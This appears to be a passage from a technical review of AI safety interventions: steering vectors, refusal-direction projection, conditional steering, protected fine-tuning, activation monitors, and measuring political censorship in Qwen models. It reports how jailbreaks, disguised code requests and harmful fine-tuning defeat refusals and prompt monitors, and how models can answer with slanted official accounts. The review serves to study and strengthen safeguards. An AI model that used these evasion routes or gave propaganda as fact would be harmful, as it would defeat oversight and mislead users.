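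| Cosine between s and p | Length of corrected vector | Component along the original vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Frank measured a cosine of about 0.05 between the political-sensitivity and safety directions in Qwen3-8B, and 0.93 at one layer of GLM-4. Removing the safety component from the political-sensitivity vector, to protect safety while steering, would preserve almost all of the steering effect in Qwen3-8B but lose most of it at that layer of GLM-4. Scaling the shortened GLM-4 vector back to length 1 doesn't recover the loss, because the vector now points 68 degrees away from the original. The rescaling also magnifies any error in the estimated directions by a factor of 2.7.

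Projection protects only the concepts a researcher thinks to include. Frank's list of protected subjects left out history and geography. Even a protected concept can change in later layers. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal component from their steering vectors, the vectors kept most of their effect on harmful replies.

### Learning which direction to remove

Instead of choosing the direction in advance, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used gradient descent to find a direction r whose removal makes a steering vector v safer. They calculate

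v* = v − (v·r)r

and scale the result back to the length of v. They searched for an r that made the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful prompts as the unsteered one, without making it refuse more harmless prompts or weakening the trait that v was meant to produce.

They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, averaged across plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

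| Steering vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88 percent of the intended effect in the 14-billion-parameter model and slightly exceeded the original effect in the other two. They also remained effective against three jailbreak methods that Li and Kasneci had not used in training. Compared with the original vectors, they increased refusals of harmless prompts by at most about 4 percentage points.

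Li and Kasneci also measured factual recall with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. When they added the vectors, with or without the correction, scores stayed within 1.5 points of the unsteered model's. Subtracting them did more damage. In the larger Qwen model, subtracting the self-awareness vector lowered the score from 62.5 to 53 percent, and subtracting the corrected vector lowered it to 54.6 percent. The same interventions did not lower the model's MMLU score, so a multiple-choice test can miss a large change in factual recall.

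Li and Kasneci conclude that the safety cost comes from a separable component of the steering vector, but their method can't show this. Suppose the steering vector is v = (1, 0) and the direction to be removed is r = (0.6, −0.8). Removing r from v gives (0.64, 0.48), and scaling this back to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6), which has a component along the second axis that v lacked. With a suitable r, the method can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees away. The results therefore show that a safer vector with a similar effect exists, which may be all a developer needs, but they don't show that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part.

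The same geometry explains why removing two, four or eight directions instead of one brought no consistent benefit. Removing one direction can already produce any result that removing eight can, so this finding doesn't show that the loss of safety lies along one dimension.

Each steering vector also needs its own correction, which takes about 90 minutes to learn on one processor for the smaller models. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for the three traits and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. The vector still raised the rate of unsafe replies by 4.7 points, compared with 10.6 before the removal. A correction learned for that vector brought the rate below the unsteered model's.

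### Steering only some prompts

Conditional steering, which Bruce Lee, Inkit Padhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a refusal vector only when a classifier detects a harmful prompt. If the classifier doesn't flag a harmless prompt, the model's answer to it doesn't change.

*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared conditional steering with Marshall and colleagues' affine edit, which is applied unconditionally. In Llama 3.1 8B, the affine edit held the average success rate of six jailbreaks to 9.3 percent, but the model averaged only 7.3 percent in mathematics and coding. With conditional steering, the model averaged 43.9 percent in those subjects, but the jailbreaks succeeded 40.5 percent of the time. Plain harmful requests succeeded only 2 percent of the time, so the classifier probably failed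 to recognise many of the requests that the jailbreaks disguised.

*HARC* also reports that conditional steering lowered the average jailbreak success rate in Llama 3.1 8B only from 43.0 to 35.5 percent. School mathematics scores fell from 74.4 to 58.0 percent, which suggests that the classifier often flagged harmless problems. Both groups tested conditional steering as a baseline for their own methods, so more careful tuning might have given better results. Neither comparison tested factual recall without answer options.

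Conditional steering can also hide factual damage. O'Brien and colleagues found a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, and clamping it at the higher setting lowered the model's MMLU score by about 33 points. If a classifier allowed this intervention on only 3 percent of the questions, the average loss would be about 1 point, but the affected questions would probably be those closest to the sensitive subject. A classifier that fires whenever a prompt mentions Tiananmen would apply the intervention to every factual question about the massacre, while scores on a general knowledge test would show almost no change.

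### Keeping fine-tuning away from refusal

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can weaken its refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads involved in both refusal and hallucination, and designed a method to protect refusal in those heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on attention outputs and used about 200 harmful prompts with refusals to find features that contribute to refusing. They then discarded any features that also contributed to wrong answers on the new task. The remaining features span a subspace S, and at each training step they replace the gradient g with

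g′ = g − (projection of g onto S)

This should let the model learn the task without changing what it represents in S. The protection may be only approximate, because the optimiser, AdamW, scales each coordinate of the gradient separately, which can turn the update partly back towards S.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after training on commonsense questions, with and without 10 percent harmful examples added. The task score is an average over seven tests of commonsense, reading and school science.

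| Training | Unsafe replies: AdvBench | Unsafe replies: StrongReject | Task score | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.3% | 67.2% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary data, LoRA | 2.9% | 1.0% | 76.4% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary data, refusal features protected | 0.6% | 0.0% | 75.1% | 36.5% |
| 10% harmful data, LoRA | 55.2% | 57.5% | 75.4% | 34.0% |
| 10% harmful data, random features protected | 40.0% | 23.0% | not given | not given |
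| 10% harmful data, refusal features protected | 4.0% | 1.9% | 73.6% | 37.8% |

Protecting 100 random features per layer reduced unsafe replies somewhat, probably because any restriction limits what the model can learn from the harmful examples. Protecting the refusal features reduced them far more. This comparison makes the result stronger evidence than Mahmoud and colleagues' steering experiment, which had no random-feature control. However, the comparison is fair only if protecting each set restricts training to a similar degree.

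The effect on factual accuracy is less certain. With ordinary data, the gain on TruthfulQA over the original model is only about one standard error, and TruthfulQA mostly measures whether a model avoids misconceptions. The school science tests depend more on stored knowledge, and there the models with protected refusal scored slightly lower than those trained with LoRA alone (78.8 against 80.0 percent on the easier set, and 52.1 against 53.3 on the harder one). Mahmoud and colleagues did not test recall of trivia or historical facts.

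They also report a 19-point gain in task score over another baseline, which they call vanilla fine-tuning. However, the seven scores they list for that baseline average 68.7 percent, not the 56.2 they give, so the gain is about 6 points.

### Retraining before intervening

Yang and colleagues argue that linear interventions fail because no single direction separates harmful from harmless content. For example, activations for harmful prompts might lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for harmless prompts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to remove. The activations still contain enough information to separate the two sets perfectly, because the two coordinates have the same sign only for harmful prompts.

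They also state a much stronger theorem, that any edit that removes all information about harmfulness distorts the activations more than replacing them all with their average, unless it makes every activation identical. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose each activation is (z, w), where z is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and w is independently 1 or −1. Setting z to zero removes all information about harmfulness and keeps w. The average squared distortion is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0). The abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, still describes erasure as infeasible in the general non-linear case.

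Yang and colleagues' proposed remedy, Concept Concentration, doesn't depend on the theorem. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the training replies to harmful prompts so that each reply reasons about the request, names any unsafe concepts and then refuses. Training on these replies is meant to concentrate information about harm along fewer directions. They combined the new data with LoFiT, which learns vectors to add to the outputs of attention heads. Using the rewritten replies instead of the originals lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks from 44.9 to 10.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0 to 16.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's average score in mathematics and coding barely changed (43.6 and 44.3 percent), but they did not test factual recall.

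The improvement may come from having the model write out its reasoning, which gives it more opportunity to notice that a disguised request is harmful, rather than from a change in how it represents harm. When Yang and colleagues replaced the specific concepts in the training data with a generic phrase, the success rate of some jailbreaks rose by more than 30 points, which is consistent with either explanation. Their evidence about the representations is mainly a two-dimensional plot of activations from one layer. A more direct test would be whether linear probes became more accurate on new jailbreaks. LoFiT also trains the model to reproduce refusals, which requires recognising harm, so its success doesn't show that harmfulness has become easier to erase.

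*HARC* takes nearly the opposite approach to the methods that keep concepts apart. It trains the model to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that a jailbreak can't suppress refusal while leaving the model's recognition of harm intact. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the loss is

loss = max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

where p is the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, q is the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction, and m is a target value. With m = 0.5, a prompt with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from weak refusal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises positive values of either cosine. A similar term applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, and another keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

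The loss trains each direction separately, so it doesn't directly require that a harm signal cause refusal. But the cosine similarity between the two directions rose in the trained layers. The table compares the results with those of conditional steering and of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Each cell gives the average success rate of four jailbreaks, the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused, and the model's MMLU score.

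| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0%, 10.9%, 69.9% | 63.2%, 9.1%, 76.4% |
| Conditional steering | 35.5%, 28.3%, 68.5% | 58.9%, 12.6%, 74.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7%, 23.9%, 69.9% | 25.7%, 33.9%, 76.0% |
| *HARC* | 9.2%, 3.5%, 69.8% | 13.3%, 2.6%, 76.3% |

The method reduced both successful jailbreaks and mistaken refusals, and barely changed MMLU scores. It was least effective against requests disguised as code, which still succeeded 29 percent of the time on Llama. Activations for these prompts were nearly perpendicular to both directions, so the training had little signal to strengthen. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

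The unchanged MMLU scores suggest that the model kept its general knowledge, but the main results include no test of truthfulness or free recall. Li and Kasneci found that TriviaQA scores can fall by more than 9 points while MMLU scores stay the same. Coupling the refusal and harm directions could also make later changes harder to isolate, because ablating refusal might then weaken the model's recognition of harm.

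### Monitoring harm instead of refusal

A monitor reads a model's activations without changing them, so it cannot damage stored facts. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of an instruction cluster by harmfulness, and they used this to build a monitor called Latent Guard. If an activation is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one, the developer can cut off the reply.

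Latent Guard identified as harmful 75 percent of the persuasion jailbreaks that had got past Qwen2's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8 percent. Overall, Latent Guard performed comparably to or better than Llama Guard 3, and it was good at recognising harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused. The 75 percent figure covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often Latent Guard would flag harmless attempts at persuasion.

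A monitor that reads only the prompt will miss attacks that hide their purpose well. *HARC* reports that the harm signal often returns once the model starts to reply. Activations during the reply resembled those for openly harmful replies when jailbreaks used a fictional persona or had another model reword the request. Monitoring the reply could therefore catch some attacks that a prompt monitor misses, although the signal stayed weaker for requests disguised as code.

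Harmfulness signals, including the one Latent Guard uses, also seem to survive malicious fine-tuning better than refusals do. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that probes could still read harmfulness in three coding models after fine-tuning led the models to accept most harmful requests. But the study trained new probes for each version of a model, so it shows only that the information survived, not that a probe trained before the fine-tuning would still work.

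More seriously, a probe may detect a prompt's subject or wording instead of harm, as the earlier tests with rewritten prompts showed. A probe that detects Chinese politics, for example, would flag a question about Tiananmen whether the model was about to answer truthfully, recite the official account or refuse. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, so a monitor built from one category could miss another.

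### What refusal counts miss

Many safety tests count how often a model refuses, which doesn't distinguish accurate answers from false ones. Frank reports that across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, ending with Qwen3.5, the refusal rate on politically sensitive questions fell from 25 percent to zero while the slant of the answers rose to its maximum. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that the censorship had disappeared.

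Frank measured slant by having Gemini 2.5 Flash score each answer from 1 (neutral and factual) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts). The scores are rough, because he found that AI judges flagged political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. The average also excludes refusals, so it includes a newer model's answers to questions that an older model refused. The rise in slant therefore doesn't necessarily mean that answers to the same questions became more slanted. But a test that counts only refusals would not detect a model that answers every question with propaganda.

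A harm monitor wouldn't catch these answers either, because a request for the history of a protest need not be harmful. Detecting them requires checking them against the historical record or finding a signal that the model retrieved one fact and stated another. The truth probes described earlier are not reliable enough for this, because they often label wrong answers as correct when the association is strong.

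Another possible approach is to translate activations into text. A written description could in principle distinguish "the user is asking about a censored event" from "the user wants to hurt someone", which a single harm score cannot do. The description could be plausible but wrong, so researchers could test it by changing the activations it refers to and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

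### Checks for a careful intervention

To show that an intervention on a safety concept lowers factual accuracy, or leaves it intact, researchers need to compare it with interventions along random directions that move the activations equally far. If the chosen direction were no different from 20 random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5 percent, of doing more damage than all of them. Researchers should also test directions for unrelated concepts, because a random direction may affect parts of the activation space that the model hardly uses. O'Brien and colleagues' philosophy feature did at least as much damage as their refusal feature, which random directions alone might not have revealed. Researchers should report factual accuracy as well as refusals for each control.

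Researchers should test several steering strengths in both directions, because side effects can appear suddenly or in only one direction. Li and Kasneci's largest losses on TriviaQA came from subtracting a vector, while adding the same vector caused none. Ablation tests should include both removing the signal exactly and replacing it with its average on prompts that lack the concept. Otherwise, researchers could mistake errors that appear only when the signal is reversed for effects of removing it.

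The factual questions should cover the topic the intervention affects. In a general test of 14,000 questions, getting all ten questions about one event wrong would lower the score by less than 0.1 percentage points. Researchers can start with facts the model gave correctly before the intervention and test them again afterward in plain completions. If the model refused or gave false answers beforehand, they can first use prompts like those of Casademunt and colleagues to find out what it knows. Questions about other events in the same country or year would show how far any damage extends.

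People then need to read the wrong answers, ideally without knowing which intervention produced them. A refusal, a vague answer, a wrong date and an account of Pearl Harbor suggest different kinds of failure, but they all count the same in an overall accuracy score. On a related task with eight categories, Frank's AI judges agreed with the human rater only 54 to 57 percent of the time. The sample also has to be large enough to rule out rare errors. If none of 32 independent answers names the wrong event, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 9 percent.
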